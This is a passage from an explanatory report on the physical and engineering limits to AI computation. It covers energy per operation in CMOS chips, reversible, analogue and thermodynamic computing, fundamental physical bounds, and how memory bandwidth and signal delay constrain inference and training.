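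His figure for a switch is close to the one above. He expects a chip made of ideal single-electron transistors at one volt to make about two errors a month. The exponential formula gives more than 200 errors a second at one electronvolt for a chip with as many switches as the H100. That chip would need about 1.5 electronvolts to match his error rate, which is a minor correction.

The figure for wires is much more doubtful. In ordinary circuit theory, charging and discharging a wire uses CV² of energy, where C is its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) and V is the voltage. A typical wire on a chip has a capacitance of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre. At one volt, that gives about 1.2 electronvolts per nanometre, close to Cannell's minimum of 1. At a tenth of a volt, the energy falls a hundredfold, to about 0.012 electronvolts per nanometre, but Cannell's minimum falls only tenfold, to 0.1.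 The agreement at one volt therefore seems to be a coincidence of the voltages chips use now rather than a law about wires.

Cannell's defence is that a wire has to erase noise at every step or errors will build up along it. He and his critics debated this at length in the online discussion *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. The defence would make sense if each nanometre held its own bit, but a short wire on a chip carries one bit as a voltage shared along its whole length.

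In the same discussion, Yudkowsky objected to the claim about the brain. He argued that each signal between two neurons involves thousands of molecules and ions that the cell must then pump back, and that each step is irreversible. He couldn't see how this could be within a factor of ten of the thermodynamic limit. Cannell replied that a synapse does much more than a switch, because it stores a connection strength, multiplies the incoming signal by it and adjusts it. An analogue device needs many charge carriers to multiply precisely, and in his essay he estimates about 100,000 for 8-bit precision. That may explain why the brain uses so many ions, but it doesn't show that a different device would need as much energy to do the same work. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* is a full-length rebuttal of Cannell's analysis.

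Another participant thought the question unimportant because even if an AI as capable as a person used 1,000 times as much power as a brain, its electricity would cost less than the local minimum wage. At 20 kilowatts and ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill would be two dollars an hour. Cannell largely agreed, and added that chip production was the bottleneck at the time.

### What conventional chips could reach

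Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate the limit for CMOS, the transistor technology of nearly all present chips, by adding up where the energy goes. They divide the energy per FLOP into a part for transistors and a part for wires:

E = (Q × N) + (c × L × N × V²).

Q is the energy lost per switch, N the number of switches per FLOP, c the capacitance per metre of wire, L the average length of wire charged per switch, and V the voltage. They assume 4-bit numbers because simpler arithmetic uses less energy and researchers have proposed ways to train neural networks at that precision.

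They take the energy per switch, Q, to be between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, starting from the Landauer limit and allowing another one or two orders of magnitude for reliability. (Their value for the limit, 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, is kT without the factor of ln 2, which makes little difference here.) The low end is about 7 kT, at which one switch in 1,400 would fail, so a chip could use it only with extensive error correction. The 58 kT needed for an error rate of one in 10²⁵ is near the middle of the range. Switching a logic gate today takes at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules, a hundred times the top of the range.

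The number of switches, N, runs from 30 to 3,000. The low end assumes a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers, which needs about 300 transistors, and that about a tenth of them switch in a given cycle, as in practical chips. The high end assumes ten times as many transistors, to allow for those that control the calculation, and that all of them switch. Ho and colleagues check this tenfold overhead against the H100, which has 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes in a cycle, or about 50,000 if only a third of the chip does this work. A 16-bit multiplier alone would need about 4,800, roughly a tenth of the 50,000.

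Wire capacitance, c, has stayed near 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre since at least 2007, and an industry roadmap forecasts no improvement over the following 15 years. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows the signal. Better insulation between the wires could reduce capacitance about fourfold at most, and the best insulators tend to be too brittle to survive manufacturing. Ho and colleagues nevertheless allow for a tenfold reduction, so this part of the estimate is generous.

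They assume a wire length, L, of 12.5 to 190 nanometres per switch, compared with roughly 240 today. The high end follows from the industry's forecast for 2037, and the low end assumes transistors near the smallest size anyone considers possible. They count only the wires inside the arithmetic circuits. A real system also moves data to and from memory, which can use more energy than the arithmetic, so it would fall short of their estimate.

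Voltage has the largest effect because the energy lost in wires grows with its square. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts, and lowering that to 0.1 would cut this loss by a factor of about 50. In theory a transistor can still work at 0.036 volts, but it would then pass only about four times as much current when on as when off. One study puts the most efficient voltage at about 0.2, since below that transistors switch so slowly that leaking current wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves. Another puts the practical minimum at 0.5. Ho and colleagues use a range from 0.1 to 0.6. They leave leakage out of their energy total because the transistor designs introduced in the 2010s leak far less than older ones, and leakage should stay negligible if the voltage isn't too low.

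If every quantity is at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, transistors use 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per FLOP and wires use 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which allows 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues drew values at random from the ranges many times and found a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. Their figure is lower because high energy use in either the transistors or the wires is enough to make the total high. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction, so about two-thirds of the draws should fall between 10¹⁵ and 2.4 × 10¹⁶.

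The paper converts this figure to 16-bit numbers to compare it with the H100. The circuit for multiplying two numbers grows with the square of their length, so a 16-bit operation should take 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. That gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule. The H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. Applying the factor of five in either direction gives a range of roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

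Ho and colleagues read this as a 50% chance that progress will stop before another 207-fold gain. That probability is only as reliable as the ranges behind it, which are informed judgements rather than measurements. The conversion to 16 bits is also uncertain, because the energy needed to move a number grows in proportion to its length rather than the square of its length. If the total energy also grew in proportion to length, the 16-bit figure would be 1.2 × 10¹⁵, more than 800 times the H100's efficiency.

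Ho and colleagues' estimate overlaps with Cannell's estimate of one or two orders of magnitude, despite the dispute over wires. They differ more on which computers their limits cover. Cannell thinks his minimum holds for any practical computer that erases information as it runs. Ho and colleagues claim to describe only digital CMOS chips, and exclude optical and analogue computing, memory that does arithmetic, and chips that recover their energy.

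### From bits to operations

Davidson and colleagues convert the Landauer limit into FLOP to estimate a more distant limit, which applies to any technology that erases information. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one erases 8 of its 16 input bits. The researchers add a little for intermediate steps and round up to ten erasures per FLOP. The Landauer limit permits roughly 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, so the maximum is roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule.

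The number of erasures per joule is well established, but the figure of ten erasures per FLOP is an assumption. An ordinary multiplier loses information at nearly every gate. A circuit with only ten erasures per FLOP would have to undo most of its intermediate steps, which is already a form of reversible computing. The estimate also includes no extra energy for reliability or speed. If each erasure took 58 kT, the result would be about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per joule.

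Davidson and colleagues put the efficiency of early-2025 chips at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, without naming a chip or a precision. Nvidia's B200, the main successor to the H100 at that time, roughly matches this at 4 bits. Nvidia rates it at about 9 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations a second for 1,000 watts, or 9 × 10¹² per joule. At 16 bits, the B200 performs a quarter as many operations per joule, about 2.25 × 10¹², which makes it only 1.6 times as efficient as the H100.

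CMOS could still improve on the B200's energy efficiency by a factor of about 130 at 16 bits and about 500 at 4 bits. The Landauer-based figure is about 3 million times (6.5 orders of magnitude) higher than 10¹³, and about 7 million times higher than the B200's 8-bit rate, which matches the precision that Davidson and colleagues assume for the limit.

Chips released since then will have narrowed these gaps, though probably not by much. Research cited by Ho and colleagues found that operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000, but only every 2.7 years since. At the slower rate, efficiency rises by a factor of about 1.7 in two years. A 207-fold gain would take about 21 years, so CMOS progress would end in the early 2040s. A 3-million-fold gain would take about 58 years. AI that speeds up chip design could shorten both periods, but it would not change either limit.

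Even the lowest figure Ho and colleagues give for switching a present-day gate is about 35,000 times the Landauer limit. In 2012, Bérut and colleagues wrote that the energy per logic operation was about 1,000 times the limit, and cited predictions, which now look much too optimistic, that chips would reach the limit within a couple of decades.

### A gigawatt for 100 days

A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Over 100 days it supplies 8.6 × 10¹⁵ joules. If all of that went into chips running at their full rated speed, the amount of computation would be:

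| Efficiency | FLOP per joule | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
| B200, 16-bit | 2.25 × 10¹² | 1.9 × 10²⁸ |
| CMOS estimate, 16-bit | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10³⁰ |
| Landauer-based estimate, 8-bit | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.6 × 10³⁵ |

The first two rows follow from the manufacturer's ratings and are reliable, except that real training runs would do less computation than they show, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and cooling and networking also take power. The third row could easily be wrong by a factor of five, and a new kind of chip could exceed it. The fourth combines a physical law with a rough guess at the number of erasures, and nobody has a design that would come near it.

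The 10²⁹ FLOP that Davidson and colleagues expected for GPT-6 would take about eight gigawatts for 100 days at the H100's efficiency. At the estimated efficiency limit for CMOS chips, it would take one gigawatt for four days. Ho and colleagues also consider an extreme case, a single training run that uses as much energy as the whole world did in 2021. With CMOS chips at their estimated limit, that run could reach about 10³⁵ FLOP in a year.

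Energy is still a small part of the cost of computation. In 2023 an H100 sold for about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000 at an industrial price of ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Including the chip and its power, a dollar bought about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations at full speed. Even if chips were free and as efficient as CMOS is likely to allow, that electricity price would limit a dollar to about 10²² operations, roughly 2,000 times as many.

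## Can other kinds of computer use less energy, and where does physics stop them all?

Other kinds of computer could use much less energy than conventional chips. There is no known minimum energy for a computation that erases no information, and a machine that tolerates noise can avoid using energy on unnecessary precision. But the savings developers have measured so far are small or apply to narrow tasks, and the largest claimed savings come from simulations. The physical limits that apply to every possible machine are too far off to constrain anything people are likely to build this century.

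### Computing without erasing

An ordinary AND gate loses about 1.19 bits of information per operation if its two inputs are random. The Toffoli gate can compute AND without losing any. It has three inputs, a, b and c. It leaves a and b unchanged and flips c only if a and b are both 1, so if c starts at 0, it ends up as a AND b. Each of the eight possible inputs gives a different output, and applying the gate again restores the original input. The Landauer limit therefore doesn't apply, and *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) notes that there is no other fundamental minimum for the heat such a gate releases.

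The gate outputs a and b along with the answer, and these extra bits pile up in a long computation. Erasing them would release the heat that the gate was meant to avoid. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed how to avoid erasing them. The machine runs the program forwards while recording every step, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the program backwards, which returns the record's memory to blank without erasing anything. This takes about twice as many steps as the original program, and the record needs memory in proportion to the running time.

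Bennett later found a way to use less memory by taking more time. The machine divides the program into segments and can save a snapshot after each. It runs the first segment, runs the second, and then undoes the first, so that only the latest snapshot remains. This takes three runs to advance two segments. Repeating the method on pairs of segments, then on pairs of pairs, and so on for n levels, takes 3ⁿ runs to advance 2ⁿ segments. A program of 1,024 segments then needs at most 11 snapshots at a time, but it takes 59,049 runs, about 58 times as many as the ordinary program.

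### Saving energy by going slowly

Reversible logic saves energy only in a circuit that can recover it. When an ordinary chip charges a wire or transistor of capacitance C to a voltage V, it connects it straight to the supply and loses ½CV² as heat, however low the resistance. An adiabatic circuit raises the supply voltage gradually, so the current never has to fall through a large voltage difference. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, gives the loss as

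(RC/T)CV²,

where R is the resistance and T the time the voltage takes to rise, which must be much longer than RC. When the voltage falls again, the charge flows back into the supply. Taking twice as long halves the loss.

An adiabatic circuit can return the charge only if it undoes its computation, because otherwise the charge has no suitable path back. Erasing a bit therefore requires a full CV² discharge. Thornton puts the switching energy of ordinary chips at about a million times the Landauer limit, so reversibility starts to save energy long before chips approach that limit.

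Leakage limits the savings, because a slower circuit has more time to leak. The table assumes that the circuit leaks a millionth of CV² in each interval of length RC, and leaves out other imperfections.

| Rise time | Lost to resistance | Lost to leakage | Total loss | Compared with ½CV² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 RC | 5% of CV² | 0.002% | 5% | 10 times less |
| 100 RC | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 50 times less |
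| 1,000 RC | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 250 times less |
| 10,000 RC | 0.01% | 1% | 1% | 50 times less |

Total energy loss is lowest at the speed where the two losses are equal. Cutting leakage a hundredfold would lower this minimum only tenfold, and the circuit would have to run at a tenth of the speed to reach it.

The table also overstates the advantage of adiabatic circuits. An ordinary component loses energy only when its value changes, whereas an adiabatic one charges and discharges in every cycle. If a tenth of the components change in each cycle, as is typical of practical chips, the ordinary circuit loses an average of 0.05CV² per component per cycle. The adiabatic one loses 2(RC/T)CV², which is less only when T exceeds 40 RC. Thornton adds that most adiabatic designs carry each signal on a pair of wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors, and that the power supply also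 loses energy.

Slower chips are less of a problem for AI than for most computing, because AI workloads divide easily among many chips. A chip running at a tenth of the speed uses a tenth of the energy per operation, and so a hundredth of the power. A data centre with a fixed power supply could then run a hundred times as many chips and do ten times as much computation. In general, computation at fixed power grows with the square root of the number of chips.

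Reversible computing is not worthwhile at recent prices, because five years of electricity for an H100 costs $3,000, only a tenth as much as the chip. Ten adiabatic chips, each running at a tenth of the H100's speed, would do the same work and save $2,700 of electricity, so the nine extra chips would have to cost less than $300 each for the switch to save money. Reversible computing could become worthwhile if chips become much cheaper or power much scarcer, but a shortage of chips makes it less attractive.

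### Chips that recover energy

DeBenedictis counts about a dozen research programmes that have built adiabatic test chips, many of which worked as expected, but none led to anything large enough to sell. He thinks the main obstacle is the inductor, the component that stores the recovered energy between cycles. An inductor's quality factor, Q, is 2π times the energy it stores divided by the energy it loses per cycle. Recovering 99% of the energy therefore requires a Q of about 630, but ordinary inductors on chips usually reach a Q of only ten or twenty.

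DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors, though he estimates that a chip like Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds of layers of them. He is more optimistic about using them in the small chips that control quantum computers, which already run at very low temperatures. He may be right about the problem, but he is also arguing for his own solution.

Vaire Computing, a London start-up, has built a more recent test chip called Ice River. *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI* (Kahn, May 2025) reported that the company claimed a 50% energy saving. The figure came from simulations of the resonator, the part that recycles the energy, and nobody had yet tested the physical chip. Hannah Earley, the company's chief technology officer, said in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* (Clarke) that her team had concentrated on the resonator and kept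 the logic "relatively simple and unoptimized".

Vaire later released measurements, which Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* summarises from a report in EE Times. At 500 million cycles a second, a conventional driver lost 1.77 times as much energy as the resonator when charging a bank of capacitors, and 1.41 times as much when running an adder. Those ratios correspond to savings of 44% and 29%. (The article dates the announcement to March 2025, which can't be right if the chip was still untested in May.)

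The figures are the company's own. They compare two ways of powering a test circuit, so they don't show that Vaire's adder beats the best conventional one. Earley said competitive performance was a goal for the second chip. According to eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*, Vaire ultimately wants to approach a 4,000-fold improvement, which would require the adder to improve by a further factor of about 2,800. FirstPrinciples reports that Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028.

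Engineers also lack software for designing adiabatic circuits, which AI can help develop. Thornton used an AI agent to help develop RENESIS, a program that converts ordinary circuit designs into adiabatic ones. Its optional optimisation steps improved 15 of 19 circuits that he had kept out of development, and the median circuit then needed 9% less energy according to the program's own model. RENESIS is useful progress on design software, but it doesn't deal with the inductors.

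### Analogue chips and the cost of precision

A digital chip uses energy to make every bit almost certainly correct. An analogue chip can represent a number as a voltage instead. A voltage V across a component of conductance G produces a current of GV, the product of the two. Joining wires adds their currents, so a grid of these components can multiply a matrix by a list of numbers in a single step.

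Thermal noise limits how precise the answer can be. The voltage on a capacitor fluctuates by about √(kT/C). To represent b bits, the circuit has to divide its voltage range, V, into 2ᵇ levels. If the gap between neighbouring levels is m times the typical fluctuation, then V = 2ᵇm√(kT/C), which gives

CV² = m² × 4ᵇ × kT.

Each extra bit of precision therefore quadruples the energy needed. Counting charge carriers gives the same rule, because a random count of N carriers varies by about √N. Telling apart the 256 levels of an 8-bit value takes about 256², or 65,536, carriers, close to Cannell's estimate of 100,000.

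Taking m = 6 to keep errors rare, the analogue minimum compares with Nvidia's B200 as follows:

| Precision | Analogue minimum per value | B200 per operation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ joules |
| 8 bits | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules | 2.2 × 10⁻¹³ joules |
| 16 bits | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules | 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules |

Analogue circuits could use much less energy than digital ones at 4 bits and somewhat less at 8. At 16 bits, they would need more than a thousand times as much energy per value. A circuit can spread this energy over many products by adding them up before it reads the result, but even with a thousand products per reading, a 16-bit analogue chip would only roughly match the B200. These figures also leave out the energy used by converters between analogue and digital signals. A designer can avoid the fourfold increase in energy by splitting each number into several less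 precise pieces, but digital chips already do this when they split numbers into bits.

Analogue chips can also search for solutions by letting their voltages settle. GeekRadar's *A 96-variable chip tackles a network puzzle by letting its voltages settle* (2026) describes a prototype from the University of Hong Kong and Zhejiang University that solved cases of Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The fastest result, one microsecond, came from a simulation of a larger circuit.

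### Computing with noise

Thermodynamic chips use thermal noise as part of the calculation. In Live Science's *'Thermodynamic computer' can mimic AI neural networks*, the physicist Stephen Whitelam compares a conventional computer to an ocean liner ploughing through the waves, and a thermodynamic one to a surfer riding them. Many thermodynamic chips consist of p-bits, which flip at random between 0 and 1 with odds that depend on the p-bits connected to them. Once a physical network of p-bits settles, it visits each state with a probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where E is the state's energy. Developers adjust the connections so that the most likely states are useful, such as realistic images.

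The approach suits programs that need a lot of randomness, which ordinary chips have to produce by calculation. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) found that an Nvidia A100 generates 3.56 billion random samples per joule under the most favourable conditions. Each sample takes about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules, roughly 100 billion times the Landauer limit.

That much room makes very large savings possible in principle. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) estimates a more than ten-million-fold energy saving for a simple example. *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025) describes a machine that turns noise into structured samples, but demonstrates it only in a digital simulation. According to IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026), researchers at the start-up Extropic and MIT claim, also from simulations, that their design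 could make some AI computations up to 10,000 times as efficient. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) cites simulations in which such devices use between a ten-thousandth and a millionth of a GPU's energy.

The claimed gains shrink as the tasks get closer to the work AI companies actually do. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) puts the gain at over 100-fold for models that resemble transformers, when its Z1 chip shares the work with conventional processors. Sharing the work limits the total saving. If the Z1 did 90% of the work and used no energy, the overall gain would still be only tenfold, because conventional processors would do the other 10%. Extropic has shipped a desktop test machine, but its summer 2026 announcement attributes gains of several orders of magnitude to "a Z1-like chip", not to that machine.

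Normal Computing, a New York company, also has a working chip, CN101. ARIA (2026), the UK research agency that funds some of the company's work, reports that Normal Computing first ran the chip in August 2025. The thousandfold gain associated with CN101 is a target, and the company has scheduled further chips up to early 2028.

Some of the better measurements come from *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026), which compares two machines with a GPU on optimisation problems. One reached the target solution with less than 2% of the GPU's energy, and the other, with a million p-bits, used 3.6 to 5.1 times less energy. But the researchers built both machines from reprogrammable digital chips, so the savings come from fitting the hardware to the problem rather than from thermal noise. The researchers also made the measurements themselves. None of the results above is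 an independent test of a thermodynamic chip on a large language model.

### The cost of erasing a bit quickly

A computer that erases bits at a useful speed has to release more heat than the Landauer limit. Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2024), in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, call the limit "almost useless" for analysing real computers, because a machine can reach it only if nothing restricts how it operates. Real computers have limited time to finish, and theorems called thermodynamic speed limits show that the minimum heat rises as that time shrinks.

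Wolpert and colleagues describe other unavoidable sources of heat. Two bits that always have the same value hold only one bit of information between them, so a process that used this connection could reset both while releasing only kT ln 2 of heat. A chip that resets them separately has to release at least twice as much. Following a repeating clock cycle also raises the minimum heat a computer must release.

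In Bérut and colleagues' bead experiment, the extra heat was about 8 kT divided by the length of the push in seconds. At one nanosecond, the same formula would give 8 billion kT, hundreds of thousands of times what a transistor uses. The formula isn't meant for such speeds, but the comparison shows how much the cost depends on the device. The bead is large, and water slows it down. For a particle in a fluid, the extra heat is at least

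kT × d²/(Dτ),

where d² is the average squared distance it has to move, D measures how quickly it diffuses and τ is the time taken. If everything else stayed the same, a particle that moved a thousandth as far could complete the reset in a millionth of the time for the same extra heat.

Salambô Dago, Ludovic Bellon and colleagues (2021) used a tiny vibrating cantilever, which meets much less friction than the bead. They reached the Landauer limit to within a measurement uncertainty of about 1%, with resets as short as 100 milliseconds. In 2022 Dago and Bellon found that faster resets warmed the cantilever because heat couldn't leave it quickly enough. This warming raises the minimum energy for a reset to kT′ ln 2, where T′ is a weighted average of the memory's temperature during the reset. Even a 100-millisecond reset takes about 180 million times as long as one clock cycle of an H100.

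Superconducting memory may also get close to the limit. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports on a superconducting bit that would use an estimated five times the minimum energy and is claimed to be a million times more efficient than today's chips. But it works at −269 °C, where even a perfect refrigerator would use about 71 joules to remove each joule of heat. That would reduce the advantage to about 14,000-fold, and real refrigerators use several times as much energy as a perfect one.

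### Limits on any machine

In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved a limit on how fast any quantum system can change. If its average energy is E above its lowest possible energy, it needs at least h/(4E) seconds to reach a state that a measurement can always distinguish from the first, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. If every operation involves a change of this kind, a machine can perform at most

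4E/h

operations a second, or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule. The machine only has to contain this energy and doesn't use it up, so the theorem limits speed rather than energy consumption. A logic gate with 10⁻¹⁶ joules could switch up to 6 × 10¹⁷ times a second, about 300 million times as fast as an H100's clock.

Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on memory in 1981. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

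2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. If it could hold more, dropping its contents into a black hole could lower the total entropy of the universe.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd applied these ideas to a computer that weighs one kilogram and fills one litre. He assumed that it could use all the energy in its mass, which by E = mc² is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, enough for 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Bekenstein's formula allows about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits in a one-litre sphere, but Lloyd estimated that the computer would hold only about 10³¹ with its matter converted into hot radiation. Its temperature would be almost 600 million degrees. If it radiated freely from its surface, it would give off as much power as the Sun and use up its energy in less than a nanosecond.

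These limits are firm because they follow from basic physics rather than from any particular design, but some have stronger support than others. The Margolus–Levitin theorem follows directly from quantum mechanics, but applying it to computation also requires assuming that each operation needs a fully distinguishable state. Stephen Jordan (2017) described theoretical quantum systems whose computing speed can grow without limit relative to their energy, and argued that a true speed limit also depends on how densely a machine can store information and how fast it can send signals. Bekenstein's bound has strong theoretical support, but nobody has tested it directly.

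Heat, manufacturing or money would stop AI progress far below any of these limits, so the limits don't help to predict when progress might slow this century. Davidson and colleagues estimate that capturing all the Sun's energy would allow roughly a billion times as much chip production as capturing energy on Earth. Computers using the Sun's entire output at the Landauer-based efficiency of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule would perform about 10⁴⁶ FLOP a second. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would perform nearly 50 times as many FLOP a second, even if each FLOP took a thousand of its operations.

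## How do bandwidth and signal delay limit training and running a model?

Bandwidth is the amount of data a connection can move per second, and latency is the delay before data starts to arrive. Memory bandwidth already limits how fast a language model can write for any one user. Training runs would probably have to be dozens of times larger than the largest of 2025 before bandwidth or latency wasted much of their computing capacity. The speed of light accounts for a small part of the delay inside a data centre, but most of the delay between distant data centres.

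### What distance costs

Light travels about 16 centimetres in one cycle of the H100's 1.83 GHz clock. It takes about 67 milliseconds to travel along the Earth's surface to the opposite side of the planet, and in that time an H100 completes about 120 million cycles. In ordinary optical fibre, where light moves at two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, the trip takes 100 milliseconds.

Moving data also takes energy. Ho and colleagues collected typical figures for modern chips, given here in picojoules (a picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules):

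| Operation | Energy in picojoules |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | about 0.15 |
| Moving one bit across a chip | 0.6 |
| Reading one bit from main memory | about 5 |
| Moving one bit off the chip | 1 to 10 |

The first figure covers only the arithmetic. The whole H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules per operation at full speed. Reading a 16-bit number from main memory takes about 80 picojoules, the same energy as the arithmetic for 500 operations. Ho and colleagues' estimate of the CMOS limit does not include this memory energy.

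### Fetching a number once and using it many times

A chip can avoid most of this data movement by using each number many times after fetching it. Arithmetic intensity measures this reuse as the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates the arithmetic intensity needed to keep an H100 fully busy. At 8-bit precision, the chip can perform 10¹⁵ multiply-adds a second, but its main memory supplies only 3.35 terabytes a second. A program therefore has to perform about 299 multiply-adds per byte, or the arithmetic circuits will be idle part of the time.

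An H100 is easy to keep busy when the matrices are large. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiply-adds but involves only 3n² numbers, including the result. If each number takes one byte and moves only once, that is n/3 multiply-adds per byte, so the H100 stays busy when n is above about 900. With smaller matrices, memory bandwidth is the bottleneck.

Moving each number only once requires enough fast memory, the small store beside the arithmetic circuits, to hold everything the chip will need again. In 1981 Jia-Wei Hong and H. T. Kung proved how much traffic is unavoidable when the matrices don't fit. If fast memory holds S numbers, the standard method of multiplying matrices has to move at least on the order of

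n³/√S

numbers. A simple procedure comes close to this minimum. The chip keeps a square block of the result in fast memory, √S numbers on each side. It reads √S numbers from one matrix and √S from the other, multiplies every possible pair, adds the products to the block, and repeats. That is S multiply-adds for every 2√S numbers it reads, an intensity of √S/2. The theorem implies that no other order of work can beat this by more than a constant factor.

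To reach 299 multiply-adds per byte, the chip needs fast memory for only about 360,000 one-byte numbers, and the H100 has room for tens of millions. The theorem's limit therefore doesn't slow large multiplications today. But because of the square root, a chip whose arithmetic becomes four times faster relative to its main memory needs 16 times as much fast memory to keep up. The arithmetic of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, sped up by about that much relative to memory between the second and seventh generations, as arithmetic speed rose 50-fold and memory bandwidth about 12-fold.

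The bound is a firm limit only for the standard method of multiplying matrices. Methods such as Strassen's have their own lower bound, which allows somewhat less traffic.

### 48 tokens a second

A language model must finish each token before it starts the next. For each token, the chip reads every weight and uses it once, so keeping a few weights in fast memory doesn't help. If a model has 70 billion one-byte weights in the main memory of an H100, reading all 70 gigabytes at 3.35 terabytes a second takes 21 milliseconds, which allows at most about 48 tokens a second for one user. The arithmetic takes only 0.07 milliseconds, so the circuits that do it are idle more than 99% of the time. Using the energy figures above, reading the weights takes nearly 3 joules per token, and the arithmetic takes about 0.02 joules.

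Batching uses circuits that would otherwise sit idle, because the chip reads each weight once and applies it to the next token of many users' texts. With about 300 users, it could produce more than 14,000 tokens a second in total, though each user would still get only 48. In practice it runs out of memory first, because it has to store the keys and values from every user's text. In a model shaped like Meta's Llama 3 70B, these take about 160 kilobytes per token at 8-bit precision, or 1.6 gigabytes for a text of 10,000 tokens. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of main memory, so after storing the weights it has room for only six such texts. Companies spread a model over several chips partly to get enough memory for large batches.

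Sparse models, or mixture-of-experts models, use only some of their weights for each token. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion weights but uses only 288 billion at a time. For a single user, this cuts the number of weights the chips must read about sevenfold. In a large batch, different tokens need different weights, so the chips read most of them anyway. Each weight is then used for only about a seventh of the batch, so it takes about seven times as many users to get the same amount of computation per weight read.

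In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large one checks them all at once, reading its weights only once. The large model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects, then adds one of its own. With a suitable acceptance rule, the output has exactly the same probability distribution as if the large model had generated it alone. If the draft has four tokens and each has an 80% chance of being accepted, a round produces 3.4 tokens on average. With a one-gigabyte draft model, this raises the 48 tokens a second to about 150. The method relies on idle arithmetic circuits, so it helps much less when a large batch already keeps them busy.

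Adding chips increases memory bandwidth but introduces communication delays. Eight H100s can read 70 gigabytes in 2.6 milliseconds, which would allow about 380 tokens a second if there were no other delay. But the chips typically have to combine their results twice in every layer. Epoch AI's study of whether AI training can keep growing until 2030 puts the delay at about 9 microseconds each time. Over 80 layers, this adds 1.5 milliseconds and lowers the speed to about 245 tokens a second. If the delay stayed the same, even an unlimited number of chips could produce no more than about 680 tokens a second.

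Putting memory closer to the processor increases bandwidth and reduces signal delay. Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, puts 44 gigabytes of fast memory on each and claims 6,000 times the H100's memory bandwidth. Two of these chips could hold the model. Reading the weights would then take very little time, and the main limit would be the delay in passing each token through the layers in order.

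### Why more chips stop helping in training

Training uses text that already exists, so a model can process millions of tokens together and use each weight many times. But some of the work must happen in order. Each step of gradient descent processes one batch of text, and the next step can't start until the previous one has adjusted the weights. Within a step, each layer needs the output of the layer before it, and the calculation then runs through the layers in reverse.

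Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe four ways to divide the work between chips within these constraints. Data parallelism gives each group of chips a copy of the model and a share of the batch, and the groups add up their results at the end of the step. Tensor parallelism splits each matrix between chips, which must exchange results after almost every multiplication. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, and expert parallelism puts different parts of a sparse model on different chips.

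Pipelines show why the size of the batch matters. The later layers have nothing to do until the earlier ones have finished, so developers cut the batch into pieces and feed them through one after another. In a simple pipeline with p stages and m pieces, the chips are idle for

(p − 1)/(p − 1 + m)

of the time. With eight stages, that is 47% for 8 pieces and 10% for 64. A newer schedule removes the idle time, but it still needs about twice as many pieces as stages. If the batch stays the same size, more pieces means smaller ones, which lowers the arithmetic intensity.

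A larger batch would solve this if it taught the model proportionately more. Each step estimates the best direction of change from a sample of text, and a larger sample makes the estimate less noisy. Once the estimate is good, further precision adds little. Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2018 that the progress from one step is roughly

maximum progress/(1 + c/b),

where b is the batch size and c is the critical batch size. When b equals c, a step makes half the maximum progress. A batch ten times larger makes 91% of it, so the developer pays for ten times the computation and gets 1.8 times the progress.

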